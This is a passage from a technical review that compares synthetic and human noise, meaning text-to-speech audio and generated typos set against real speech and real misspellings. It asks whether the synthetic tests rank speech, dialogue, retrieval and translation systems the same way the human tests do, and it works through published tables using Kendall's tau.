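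The recogniser's mistakes are real, but the speech differs from a user's. The text-to-speech program usually has a standard accent and reads the text exactly, without hesitation or background noise. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) found differences even between recordings of real speakers and cloned voices reading the same text. Only the recordings contained background speakers, radio beeps, breathing and microphone noise. People also varied their pace within a sentence, while the clones usually kept a steady rate.

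### New wording as well as new voices

Liu and colleagues built a toolkit called LAUG that alters written requests in four ways. It changes individual words, rewrites whole sentences with a language model, simulates speech recognition by the read-aloud method, and inserts hesitations and self-corrections, as in "I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge". They applied it to MultiWOZ, a collection of written conversations about booking trains, hotels and restaurants. The models had to extract what the user wanted and details such as the destination. F1 measures how well they did this.

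To check the toolkit against real speech, the researchers took 120 combinations of requests from the test set and had people express each one in two ways, using their own words. The speakers recorded themselves on their own computers, with whatever noise was around them. The recogniser from the simulation then transcribed the 240 utterances.

Five models were run on the simulated tests, but only BERT and MILU, an older recurrent network, were run on the real one. Each had two versions, one trained on the original conversations and one trained further on text altered by LAUG. The drops in this table were calculated for this report.

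| F1 | Clean | Simulated (average of four) | Real speakers | Drop, simulated | Drop, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILU | 91.33 | 84.28 | 63.55 | 7.05 | 27.78 |
| MILU, further training | 91.39 | 88.64 | 66.77 | 2.75 | 24.62 |
| BERT | 93.40 | 86.95 | 65.22 | 6.45 | 28.18 |
| BERT, further training | 93.32 | 91.06 | 69.12 | 2.26 | 24.20 |

The simulated and real tests rank the models identically by score (tau 1, computed here), while the clean ranking has a tau of only 0.33 with the real one. The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because BERT could be expected to beat MILU and further training could be expected to help. Only the order of MILU with further training and BERT without it was in doubt. BERT leads on clean text, and MILU leads on both noisy tests. But MILU's lead on real speech is 1.6 points, which is less than the standard error of about 3 points that a score of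 65% on 240 utterances would have if each utterance were simply right or wrong (computed here).

The rankings by performance drop on simulated errors and on real speech have a tau of 0.67 (computed here). Without further training, BERT loses less than MILU on the simulated sets and slightly more on real speech. The 0.4-point difference on real speech is far too small to show that BERT is more fragile than MILU.

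The losses differ much more clearly in size. Without further training, the models lose about 7 points on the simulated sets and 28 on real speech. The 7-point figure is an average over four disturbances. Simulated speech recognition alone lowers MILU's score by 13.4 points and BERT's by 11.1 (computed here), which is still less than half the loss on real speech.

The larger loss comes partly from recognition errors and partly from unfamiliar wording, because the real utterances are new sentences. Liu and colleagues found unfamiliar wording in 44% of BERT's errors on these utterances, features of speech in 29% and noise in 25%, with some errors in more than one group. For example, BERT detected no request in the correctly transcribed question "How much should I pay for the train ticket?" Scores on correct transcripts of all 240 utterances would have separated the effect of the wording from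 that of the recogniser.

### The same words in synthetic and human voices

A public competition made that separation possible. In *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)*, Soltau, Shafran and colleagues (2022) asked whether synthetic speech could stand in for human speech. They produced three spoken versions of the user's side of the MultiWOZ test conversations. In the first, a program read the text aloud. In the second, crowdworkers read the same text, and in the third they rephrased it in their own words but kept the names and times. At every turn, a system had to list all the details of the user's request so far, and its score was the share of turns on which the whole list was correct.

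*Adapting Text-based Dialogue State Tracker for Spoken Dialogues* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) gives the official scores for 11 systems entered by six teams. Kendall's tau between the system rankings on synthetic speech and on human speech is 0.84 when people read the text and 0.95 when they rephrase it (computed here). Scores on synthetic speech ranged from 21 to 44, which made many pairs of systems easy to rank.

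The synthetic test missed a gap between two systems near the top. Yoon and colleagues' main system scored 40.2 on synthetic speech, and a system from the winning team scored 40.4. When people read the same words aloud, the scores fell to 31.9 and 36.1. Yoon and colleagues had trained a separate model to correct recognition errors, and the competition's training audio was all synthetic, so the model may have learned to correct mistakes that human voices don't cause.

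*OLISIA* (Jacqmin, Druart and colleagues, 2023), the winning team's paper, reports that scores were on average 14.3% lower on human than on synthetic speech, and another 3.4% lower when people rephrased the text. Rephrasing therefore mattered much less here than LAUG's error analysis suggests.

Both sets of human recordings are probably easier than real use. Soltau and colleagues discarded recordings with unintelligible speech or loud background noise. They also noticed that people reading the text aloud sounded like they were reading, and that the recordings had fewer hesitations and self-corrections than natural conversation.

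Ranking systems by how much their scores drop requires clean scores, which the organisers give for 12 versions of their own baseline system (three model sizes, each with four kinds of training data). The training data contained either the original conversations or about 100 times as many, with different names and times, and came either as written text or as transcripts of synthetic speech. The table shows how well two predictors match the rankings on recordings of people reading the text aloud. Drops are predicted from clean scores by assuming that the system with the highest clean score loses the most.

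| Kendall's tau with the ranking on human speech (computed here) | Clean scores as predictor | Synthetic speech as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Drop in points | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Relative drop | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The synthetic test clearly improves on the clean ranking for predicting relative drops, but it adds nothing for drops in points, because systems that score higher on clean text have more points to lose. With 12 systems, this is better evidence than the perfect tau for speech drops among *NoiseQA*'s four models, though the 12 versions are too closely related to count as independent systems. They were also unusually easy to rank by drop, since their relative losses on synthetic speech ran from 5% to 39%, and most real choices involve smaller differences.

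Soltau and colleagues concluded that synthetic speech can't replace human speech, and they are right when the aim is to measure the size of the losses. The best baseline lost 4.6 points on synthetic speech and 11.2 points when people read the same words (losses computed here).

### Searching with a spoken question

A system that answers questions from a large collection must first find a relevant passage, and one misrecognised name can make it retrieve the wrong one. *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval* (Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas, 2022) gives the example of "who is the owner of reading football club", where a speech recogniser may transcribe "reading" as "retting".

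The researchers had four non-native English speakers (French, Greek, Indian and Russian) read aloud 700 questions that users had typed into Google. For comparison, Google's text-to-speech program read the same questions in an American accent, and the same recogniser transcribed both the human and synthetic speech. The researchers then tested three versions of a dense retriever: one with ordinary training, one also trained with synthetic typos, and one also trained with transcripts of synthetic speech. They scored each version by how often the answer appeared in its top five passages.

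| Training | Clean (full test set) | Synthetic voice | Human voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.26 | 38.88 | 16.64 |
| With typos | 67.47 | 46.91 | 24.82 |
| With synthetic speech | 66.67 | 55.38 | 29.98 |

The synthetic and human scores rank the three systems in the same order (tau = 1), and they still do when the top 20 or top 100 passages count (computed here). Rankings of three systems can easily match by chance, but this match is more informative than most. The noisy scores are at least 5 points apart, while the clean scores are within 1.2 points of each other. The clean ranking also has a tau of only 0.33 with the human one.

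Because the clean scores are so close, the rankings by score drop almost certainly agree too. Calculating the drops exactly would require clean scores for the 700 questions alone, but the published scores cover the full test set. Relative to those full-set scores, the retriever with ordinary training loses about 27 points with the synthetic voice and 50 with human voices (computed here).

A different accent setting wouldn't have closed this gap. On the full test set, the recogniser got 20.7% of the words wrong with the American synthetic voice and 24.8% with the Indian one. It got 44.0% wrong for the Indian reader, who read 200 of the questions. Some of the difference could be due to the choice of questions, but the error rate was above 35% for all four readers.

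The synthetic test may also favour systems that have trained on synthetic speech. Training with synthetic speech beats training with typos by 8.5 points on the synthetic voice and 5.2 points on human voices (computed here). As a percentage, the gain is slightly larger on human voices, so this result alone is ambiguous. In the competition, however, the largest baseline with the expanded training data gained 6.3 points on synthetic speech from training on transcripts instead of written text, but only 3.9 on human speech (computed here). The percentage gain was also smaller on human speech. Typo training has no such advantage on the synthetic speech test, and it beats ordinary training by about 8 points with either kind of voice.

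### Current speech recognisers and voice models

Synthetic voices have improved since these studies. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) tested 19 open speech recognisers, including recent ones, on 507 recordings of people reading Turkish sentences. They made synthetic copies of every recording with three text-to-speech programs, using both a built-in voice and a clone of the speaker's voice.

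Kendall's tau between the recognisers' error rates on real and synthetic speech was 0.78, 0.80 and 0.90 with the three built-in voices, and 0.85, 0.91 and 0.95 with the cloned voices. On a smaller panel of six recognisers, tau was 1 for every kind of synthetic speech, meaning the rankings were identical. That panel included the smallest and one of the largest Whisper models, so the identical rankings partly reflect how different the recognisers were.

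Tuncer and colleagues rate synthetic speech by the number of randomly chosen real recordings that would estimate a recogniser's error rate equally well. The clone that best reproduced which sentences were hard gave one of the worst estimates, matching just four recordings, because its speech was much easier to recognise than the real speaker's. The best combination in the 19-recogniser test, a clone from another program with the sound of the original recording added, matched 70. Adding that sound helped only when the synthetic speech was too easy to begin with. They conclude that synthetic speech is good enough for coarse comparisons of recognisers but can't separate close ones or show how accurate they are.

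Rank agreement may also depend on the language and the task. *Prosodic ABX* (2026) measures whether speech models can distinguish words by pitch, tone or stress. The rank correlation between models' results on synthetic and natural speech was 0.81 for Japanese but 0.52 for Mandarin, with a wide confidence interval.

The recent tests of models that respond directly to spoken requests are small. *VoxMind* (2026) tests one voice agent on 150 requests that people recorded, 60 of them with deliberate stuttering, hesitation or background noise. The agent scored 86.0% and 60.7% on the two measures, compared with 93.3% and 67.3% on synthetic speech versions of the same requests. Testing one system can't show whether a ranking would change, but the result suggests that a recent agent still scores about 7 points lower on human speech than on synthetic speech.

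*Hearing is Believing?* (2026) found almost no difference between synthetic and human voices on maths questions. On 100 questions, GPT-4o-Mini-Audio-Preview scored 95.0% with a synthetic voice and averaged 95.7% with three human readers, while Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct scored 47.0% and 49.0%. The two models were almost 50 points apart, so differences this small could not change their order.

Human recordings don't guarantee a useful ranking either. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025) compares 20 fixed audio benchmarks with the preferences of people who talked to the models. None ranked the models exactly as the users did. The closest was a test of guessing a speaker's age, which has little obvious connection to being a good assistant.

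### Misspelled requests

Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021) present a test suite for typed requests to booking systems and voice assistants in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*. It is meant to cover seven kinds of noise that occur in real use. Trained staff wrote the abbreviations, synonyms, paraphrases and other variants, but a program produced the misspellings. It replaced 15% of the words with misspellings from a public collection of errors people had made, such as "flite" for "flight". The paper calls these misspellings natural, although a program inserted them.

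Sengupta and colleagues give two reasons for using a program to misspell words: it can produce high-quality misspellings in English, and misspelling words on purpose is not a natural task for people. The second reason is a good argument against asking staff to invent errors, but it doesn't apply to *NoiseQA*, whose typists made their errors by accident. Sengupta and colleagues' suite can't show whether inserted misspellings rank systems the same way natural ones would, because it has no natural misspellings to compare them with and all the systems tested are versions of BERT.

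## Search queries: generated typos against misspellings from a query log

Search allows a sharper comparison than question answering because many retrievers work about equally well on clean queries but very differently on misspelled ones. Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, trained ten dense retrievers whose scores lie within 1.5 points of each other on clean queries but spread over 14.5 points on queries with synthetic typos. Their ranking on misspelled queries therefore reflects robustness much more than general ability, unlike the ranking of BiDAF and BERT.

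### Two sets of misspelled queries

The synthetic test uses MS MARCO, a collection of Bing users' queries and 8.8 million web passages. A program puts one typo into each of 6,980 test queries. It picks a word, skipping very short words and common ones such as "the". Then it inserts, deletes or substitutes a random letter, swaps two neighbouring letters, or substitutes a letter from an adjacent key. Researchers usually run the program ten times and average the scores, so that the random choice of typos has little effect on the result.

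Most of these queries have only one passage known to be relevant, so the usual measure is MRR@10. A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to 1/10 if it is tenth. The query scores 0 if no relevant passage is in the top ten.

In *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) built DL-Typo, a test set of real misspelled queries, because generated typos may differ from those that search engines receive. It contains 60 queries from AOL's search log, each paired with a human annotator's correction. Retrievers search the same 8.8 million passages with both versions of each query. Assessors judged an average of 64 passages per query on a four-point scale from irrelevant to perfect. The main measure, nDCG@10, compares the top ten results with the best possible ranking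 and gives more credit for highly relevant passages near the top. All scores below are multiplied by 100.

### How one typo misleads a retriever

BERT's tokeniser splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "information" is a single piece, but Zhuang and Zuccon show that "infromation" becomes four ("in", "fr", "oma" and "tion"). The retriever then computes the query's vector from fragments that have little to do with its meaning. Most of the synthetic typos changed two or three pieces in queries that averaged seven pieces, and the more pieces a typo changed, the worse the retriever performed.

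Some typos are harmless because they leave the original word's tokens intact. In an example from the 2022 study by Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, "robustnessd" still splits into "robust", "ness" and a stray "d". The study also found that typos did the most damage in words that were rare in the training data.

CharacterBERT, a variant of BERT, avoids the splitting by building one vector for each word from its letters. On its own, this helped only a little in Zhuang and Zuccon's tests, raising the score on synthetic typos from 13.6 to 15.9.

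The larger gain came from a training method they call self-teaching. For a query $q$, the retriever turns its similarity to each candidate passage $p$ into a probability $s_q(p)$. The program makes a misspelled copy $q'$, and training minimises

$$-\log s_q(p^{+}) + \sum_p s_{q'}(p)\,\log\frac{s_{q'}(p)}{s_q(p)}$$

where $p^{+}$ is the relevant passage. The first term rewards ranking that passage highly for the clean query. The second is zero when the misspelled query gives every passage the same probability as the clean one, and grows as the two diverge. CharacterBERT with self-teaching scored 26.3 on synthetic typos, almost twice as much as plain BERT, and both scored 32.5 on clean queries.

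### Agreement among closely matched retrievers

Tasawong and colleagues trained BERT and CharacterBERT in five ways each. The first, plain training, uses only clean queries. The second adds queries with typos, and the third also pulls the vectors of a query and its misspelled copy together. The fourth is self-teaching. The fifth is their own method, dual self-teaching, which also trains the model to find the right query for a passage so that the vectors of different queries stay apart.

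| Retriever | MS MARCO, clean (MRR@10) | MS MARCO, synthetic typos (MRR@10) | DL-Typo, corrected (nDCG@10) | DL-Typo, misspelled (nDCG@10) | DL-Typo, misspelled (MRR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, plain | 33.1 | 14.3 | 68.2 | 27.6 | 43.1 |
| BERT, typos | 33.4 | 22.7 | 68.2 | 39.8 | 53.0 |
| BERT, typos and matched vectors | 33.5 | 23.4 | 66.8 | 38.7 | 53.6 |
| BERT, self-teaching | 33.3 | 23.7 | 67.7 | 39.2 | 52.5 |
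| BERT, dual self-teaching | 33.6 | 26.0 | 67.3 | 43.2 | 55.8 |
| CharacterBERT, plain | 32.1 | 16.2 | 64.3 | 26.8 | 37.6 |
| CharacterBERT, typos | 32.6 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 41.4 | 57.8 |
| CharacterBERT, typos and matched vectors | 33.0 | 26.3 | 67.7 | 46.6 | 63.5 |
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching | 33.2 | 27.4 | 65.0 | 46.9 | 61.9 |
| CharacterBERT, dual self-teaching | 33.2 | 28.8 | 67.3 | 52.9 | 74.2 |

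The synthetic MRR@10 and the natural nDCG@10 rank only 3 of the 45 model pairs differently, which gives a tau of 0.87 (computed for this report, like the other taus in this section). The tau with the natural ranking is 0.13 for the clean MS MARCO scores and −0.04 for the scores on DL-Typo's own corrected queries. Almost all the information these scores give about the natural ranking therefore comes from the synthetic test.

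Anyone would expect training on typos to beat plain training, so the two plain retrievers make agreement easier. Without them, tau is still 0.86.

When the natural test is scored with MRR, tau falls to 0.78. But MRR and nDCG@10, calculated from the same results for the same 60 queries, have a tau of only 0.82 with each other. The synthetic test agrees with either measure about as well as the two agree with each other, so the remaining disagreement may only be noise, which limits how high any tau can go in a test this small.

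The three reversed pairs support this reading, since none differs by more than 1.1 points in nDCG@10 on DL-Typo. Tasawong and colleagues found that even dual self-teaching's 3.4-point lead over the next-best BERT on that test was not statistically significant. Retraining can shift scores by as much, since BERT with self-teaching scored 43.3 on DL-Typo in Zhuang and Zuccon's study and 39.2 in Tasawong and colleagues' study. One of the reversed pairs, plain BERT and plain CharacterBERT, is not reversed in Zhuang and Zuccon's results. Their nine systems, which include keyword search and two retrievers trained by other groups, rank in the same order on both tests.

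The rankings by drop in score also agree. Tau between the drop in MRR@10 on synthetic typos and the drop in nDCG@10 on real ones is 0.91, or 0.87 for relative drops. Both values are higher than those for question-answering systems on typed questions.

*Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2024) provides a second comparison, with seven versions of BERT. Synthetic typos and real misspellings never rank a pair in opposite orders, whichever measure is used for the real misspellings. Two versions tie on synthetic typos, so tau for nDCG@10 is 0.95 rather than 1, compared with 0.48 for the clean ranking. Ranking the versions by how much their scores drop gives a tau of 0.90. This evidence is only partly new because two of the seven are retrained versions of retrievers in the table above.

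The seven versions of BERT in *NoiseQA* showed no such agreement on typed questions, partly because half of the retyped questions contained no errors. In both search-query tests, every query is misspelled.

Earlier studies found errors in about 10–20% of search queries, according to *Embedding-based Query Spelling Correction* (Zelch, Lahmann and Hagen, 2024). When Zhuang and Zuccon varied the share of misspelled queries in DL-Typo, CharacterBERT with self-teaching overtook plain BERT at 8%, but its lead became statistically significant only at about 30%. Ranking models on misspelled queries alone, whether real or synthetic, therefore exaggerates how much robustness to typos matters to the average user.

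### Real misspellings chosen to resemble synthetic ones

DL-Typo is less natural than its source, a collection by the research group Webis (2017) that contains 54,772 hand-checked queries, 9,171 of them with alternative spellings. Zhuang and Zuccon chose 60 queries from it by error type rather than at random: 15 with an extra letter, 15 with a missing letter, 15 with two neighbouring letters swapped, three with a wrong letter from an adjacent key and 12 with some other wrong letter. These five error types are the operations of the program that makes the synthetic typos.

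Searchers make other errors too. Zelch and colleagues classified the 63 errors they found in 200 queries from ANTIQUE, a collection of questions for testing search engines:

| Type of error | Errors in ANTIQUE | Queries in DL-Typo |
|---|---|---|
| Missing letter | 14 | 15 |
| Extra letter | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong letter | 8 | 15 |
| Swapped letters | 4 | 15 |
| Missing or extra space | 13 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong special character | 19 | 0 |

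Half of the errors (32 of 63) are of types that DL-Typo leaves out. Many of the special-character errors are missing apostrophes, and Zelch and colleagues suspect that software removed the apostrophes before the queries were stored. Even without the special-character errors, 13 of the remaining 44 are spacing errors. Among the four types that DL-Typo covers, missing letters are more than three times as common as swapped letters, while DL-Typo has equal numbers of each.

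After the selection, the errors still reflect which words people misspelled and which letters they substituted, as in "grammer" for "grammar". DL-Typo therefore tests whether random placement and random letters change the order of retrievers, and they hardly do. It can't test whether a different mixture of errors would change it.

CharacterBERT's advantage over BERT could shrink or disappear on queries with missing spaces, but none of these studies tested that. A missing space fuses two words, and CharacterBERT has to represent the result with one vector, while BERT's tokeniser can often split it again.

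### Training on the typos in the test

Tasawong and colleagues tested ten retrievers, eight of which were trained on typos from the same program that produced the synthetic test. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024) tested seven, five of which were trained on typos from the TextAttack toolkit, made with the same kinds of edit as the synthetic test. As with training on synthetic speech, this overlap may make a retriever look better on the synthetic test than in real use.

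Zhuang and Zuccon also added synthetic typos to two small sets of MS MARCO queries from a retrieval competition. These sets have the same kind of graded judgements as DL-Typo, so results on all three can be compared using nDCG@10. Plain BERT loses 51% and 49% of its nDCG@10 on the two synthetic sets, and 61% on DL-Typo. CharacterBERT with self-teaching recovers 71% and 62% of the lost points on the synthetic sets, but only 43% on DL-Typo. These percentages were computed for this report.

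All nine systems lose a larger share of their score on real misspellings than on synthetic typos. The average loss is 48% on real misspellings, compared with 34% and 31% on the two synthetic sets (computed here). In *NoiseQA*, by contrast, synthetic errors in typed questions were far more damaging than real ones. The three query sets contain different queries, so the typos may not account for the whole difference.

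Zhuang, Shou and colleagues (2023), in *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval*, trained two retrievers with synthetic typos and again with real misspellings from a commercial search engine's log, then tested them on other users' misspellings. Training with real misspellings instead of synthetic typos raised MRR@10 from 61.9 to 65.6 for one retriever and from 74.4 to 77.5 for the other, and hardly changed scores on correctly spelled queries. Synthetic typos are thus a good but imperfect substitute for real ones in training. The better retriever led by about 12 points with either kind.

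### ToRoDer and the unjudged passages

Zhuang and colleagues' ToRoDer was the better of those two retrievers. Its training introduces typos much earlier than that of the others. Before it learns to search, it is trained to recover the original text of passages in which the program has misspelled about 30% of the words.

Zhuang and colleagues compared the full version of ToRoDer with ten other systems. It came first on both tests by a wide margin, but the two rankings of all eleven systems match less closely than in the earlier comparisons. The synthetic MRR@10 and the natural nDCG@10 order 8 of the 55 pairs of systems differently, and tau is 0.69.

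Missing relevance judgements could explain most of this. Zhuang and Zuccon chose the passages for assessors to judge by collecting the top ten results of seven systems: keyword search and six versions of BERT and CharacterBERT. If another retriever finds a passage that nobody judged, nDCG@10 counts it as irrelevant. All eight reversals involve CoCondenser or SimLM, two strong retrievers outside the original seven. On average, more than five of their top ten passages for misspelled queries were unjudged.

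SimLM came third on synthetic typos but eighth on DL-Typo. Zhuang and colleagues also used a measure that can show how much the missing judgements could affect a score. SimLM scores 14.6 if every unjudged passage is irrelevant and 49.4 if every one is relevant. BERT with self-teaching, whose results are fully judged, scores 22.1, which is within that range, so we can't tell from DL-Typo which of the two is better.

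Recall@1000, the share of known relevant passages that appear in the first thousand results, is less sensitive to this problem because a few unjudged passages near the top hardly affect it. When both tests are scored by recall, they disagree on only 3 of the 55 pairs, and tau is 0.89.

The gaps in the judgements don't undermine the main result for Tasawong and colleagues' retrievers. Dual self-teaching came first on DL-Typo even though it did not contribute to the judged passages, so favourable judging cannot explain its lead.

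### A larger log with fewer restrictions

The commercial log also provides a natural test without quotas for edit types. It has 31,719 queries, each with about six misspelled versions from users. Clicks served as relevance judgements. The engine's spell-checker supplied the corrections, so the test omits errors that the spell-checker cannot fix.

Four systems searched this collection without training on it. Their order by MRR@10 has a tau of 0 with their order on synthetic MS MARCO typos. Typos are not the main cause, because the order on correctly spelled queries changes just as drastically. BM25, a keyword method, is last on MS MARCO and first on the commercial collection. Relative drops are more comparable:

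| Relative drop in MRR@10 (computed here) | MS MARCO, synthetic typos | Commercial log, real misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 49% | 63% |
| CoCondenser | 41% | 56% |
| SimLM | 42% | 55% |
| ToRoDer | 6% | 24% |

Only CoCondenser and SimLM swap places, and they are a point apart on both tests. The loss is about 1.3 times as large on the commercial log as on MS MARCO for the three systems without special training, but four times as large for ToRoDer. Some of the increase may be due to the unfamiliar collection, but the pattern fits the suspicion that a synthetic test makes retrievers trained on synthetic typos look better than they are.

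### Spelling correctors

Search engines commonly correct a query before they search. Zhuang and Zuccon tested this by putting each of two spell-checkers in front of plain BERT and plain CharacterBERT. They used Microsoft's commercial spell-checker and pyspellchecker, a free program that looks for frequent words a few edits away. When these four combinations are added to their nine systems, the synthetic and real tests order 5 of the 78 pairs differently, which lowers tau from 1 to 0.87. In four of those five pairs, a combination with pyspellchecker beats the other system on real misspellings but loses to it on synthetic typos.

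The comparison with ToRoDer is more serious for the synthetic test. Zhuang and colleagues put the Microsoft spell-checker in front of CharacterBERT and SimLM:

| Drop in points (computed here) | MRR@10, synthetic | nDCG@10, natural | Recall@1000, synthetic | Recall@1000, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker and CharacterBERT | 2.2 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Spell-checker and SimLM | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
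| ToRoDer | 2.5 | 8.6 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching | 6.3 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 11.2 |

ToRoDer and the two combinations look equally robust to synthetic typos when measured by MRR@10. On real misspellings, ToRoDer loses 8.6 points, while the combination with CharacterBERT loses almost nothing. When measured by recall, ToRoDer loses the least on synthetic typos but more than either combination on real ones. Zhuang and colleagues point out that Microsoft trained its spell-checker on a large number of real users' typos. ToRoDer was trained on typos from the program, so each approach does best on the kind of error in its training data.

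The evidence from DL-Typo is limited because it has only 60 queries and incomplete judgements. The only statistically significant difference on DL-Typo between ToRoDer and the combinations is in nDCG@10, where CharacterBERT with the spell-checker scores 71.4 and ToRoDer 59.8. On synthetic typos, ToRoDer leads the same system by 38.3 to 30.4. A search company relying on the synthetic result could have replaced its spell-checker with a retriever that handles its users' misspellings worse.

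Tests that contain only misspelled queries can also hide the harm a spelling corrector does to correctly spelled ones. Pyspellchecker raises plain BERT's score on DL-Typo from 28.3 to 47.5. But when Zelch and colleagues applied it to the 200 ANTIQUE queries, it fixed 17 of the 63 errors, wrongly changed 75 queries and reduced the nDCG@10 of keyword search from 51 to 43. Lahmann (2024) tested it on the collection DL-Typo comes from and also found it unsuitable for web queries because it alters abbreviations and names.

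### Retrievers built on large language models

Newer retrievers often use a large language model (LLM) in place of BERT. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these and two older designs on typos generated by Zhuang and Zuccon's program. On MS MARCO, the older Contriever lost about 42% of its nDCG@10. Three general-purpose LLM retrievers (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) lost 6% to 12%. DIVER and ReasonEmbed, which also use LLMs but specialise in queries that require reasoning, lost about 27%.

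These drops are large enough to change how the models rank. Contriever scores 9 points higher than DIVER on clean queries, but both score about 23 with typos (calculated from the approximate drops). Either could easily score higher on real misspellings.

Li and colleagues did not use DL-Typo or any other set of real misspellings, so they could not check whether the models would rank the same way on real errors. They suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that the general-purpose models are robust because they were trained on large amounts of untidy web text. If so, real misspellings may harm these models less than random edits do, because real misspellings are common on the web. BERT-based retrievers trained on generated typos showed the opposite pattern, with real misspellings harming them more.

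## Machine translation: generated errors against misspellings people made

Machine translation researchers have mostly debated whether training a model on generated typos helps it handle misspellings people made. Although this is a different question from whether two tests rank models alike, the papers report enough scores to check the rankings too. Most of their human errors are misspellings inserted into the text, and only the studies of social media posts use errors left where people made them.

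### Three systems and two languages

Belinkov and Bisk tested three systems that translate German and Czech transcripts of talks into English. charCNN builds a vector for each word from its letters, char2char processes the whole sentence letter by letter, and Nematus splits words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. None had been trained on noisy text. The scores are in BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one.

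| BLEU | Clean | Swapped letters | Key errors | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German: charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| German: char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| German: Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
| Czech: charCNN | 25.99 | 6.56 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| Czech: char2char | 25.71 | 3.90 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
| Czech: Nematus | 29.65 | 2.94 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

In German, both kinds of synthetic error rank the systems in the same order as the human misspellings do, so tau is 1 (computed here, like the other taus in this section). In Czech, both kinds reverse the order, so tau is −1. Nematus is the best Czech system on clean text and on human misspellings, but the worst on swaps and key errors.

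With only three systems, either result would occur by chance one time in six, and the Czech scores on human misspellings lie within 1.7 points of each other. Still, the number of altered words could plausibly explain the reversal. The key-error program changed a letter in every word, and the swap program altered nearly every word of four letters or more, while the list of human misspellings covered only half of the Czech words. A system like Nematus can still translate intact words well, but the synthetic tests left hardly any.

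When models are ranked by drop, tau is 1 in German and 0.33 in Czech, again for both swaps and key errors. Ranking them by relative drop instead lowers tau to 0.33 in German and −0.33 in Czech.

The choice of synthetic error matters even more for a model that Belinkov and Bisk designed to resist scrambling. It represents a word by the average of its letters' vectors, so the order of the letters has no effect. On French text with all letters scrambled, it scores 34.3 and charCNN scores 1.7, but on human misspellings charCNN leads 17.4 to 12.6. The ranking also reverses in German and Czech, so a benchmark built from scrambled words would put the wrong model first for human misspellings in all three languages.

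### Training on one kind of error

Belinkov and Bisk then trained charCNN on noisy text and tested each version on every kind of noise. These are some of the German results:

| Training text | Clean | Swapped letters | Scrambled words | Key errors | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Swapped letters | 32.66 | 34.76 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
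| Scrambled words | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Key errors | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Scrambled words and key errors | 32.03 | 31.57 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
| Human misspellings | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| All three | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Each version does well on the kind of error it was trained on. Training on key errors raises the score on key errors from 6.4 to 33.3 but leaves the score on human misspellings unchanged. No version trained only on synthetic errors gained more than 1.6 points on human misspellings in any of the three languages (computed here). Belinkov and Bisk concluded that only models trained on human misspellings can translate text containing them reasonably well.

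These results also show how training on the errors in a test affects the ranking. Six versions in each language were trained without human misspellings. Their scores on key errors span 19 to 36 points, depending on the language, while their scores on human misspellings span about 2 points. Between these two tests, tau is 0.33 in French, −0.07 in German and 0.47 in Czech. With swaps as the synthetic test, tau is negative in all three languages (−0.33, −0.20 and −0.47). The exact values mean little because small differences on human misspellings are hard to rank. But whatever the tau, a synthetic test is misleading if it shows a 30-point advantage between versions that score almost the same on human misspellings.

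Belinkov and Bisk classified about 40 of the German misspellings to find out why training on synthetic errors did not help. They attributed 34% to the sound of the word, as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% to omitted letters, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren", and their programs produced neither kind of error.

Overlap between the training and test text explains the success of training on human misspellings. The program drew misspellings for both from the same list, so the model could learn many of the test's misspellings as if they were ordinary words. Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge the overlap and report that the share of unseen words was similar for clean and misspelled text. When a later experiment removed the overlap, the benefit of training on misspellings disappeared.

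### A milder mix of edits

That experiment was part of the reply by Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. They used the same languages, kind of test and sources of misspellings. Their Transformer, like charCNN, built word vectors from letters. During training, 60% of the words stayed clean, and the rest were divided equally among four edits: deleting a letter, inserting one, replacing one with a random letter, and swapping two neighbouring letters.

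This mix did help with human misspellings. The table shows the gain in BLEU over a model trained on clean text, at four rates of misspelling:

| Misspelled words in the test | German | French | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.67 | +0.33 | −0.39 |
| 2–3% | +0.22 | +1.15 | −0.12 |
| 6–13% | +3.39 | +3.59 | +0.60 |
| 25–54% | +10.85 | +7.95 | +2.27 |

At the highest rate, training recovered 50% of the loss in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. At 2–3%, which is closer to the rate in human writing, it gained about 1 point in French and almost nothing in the other two languages.

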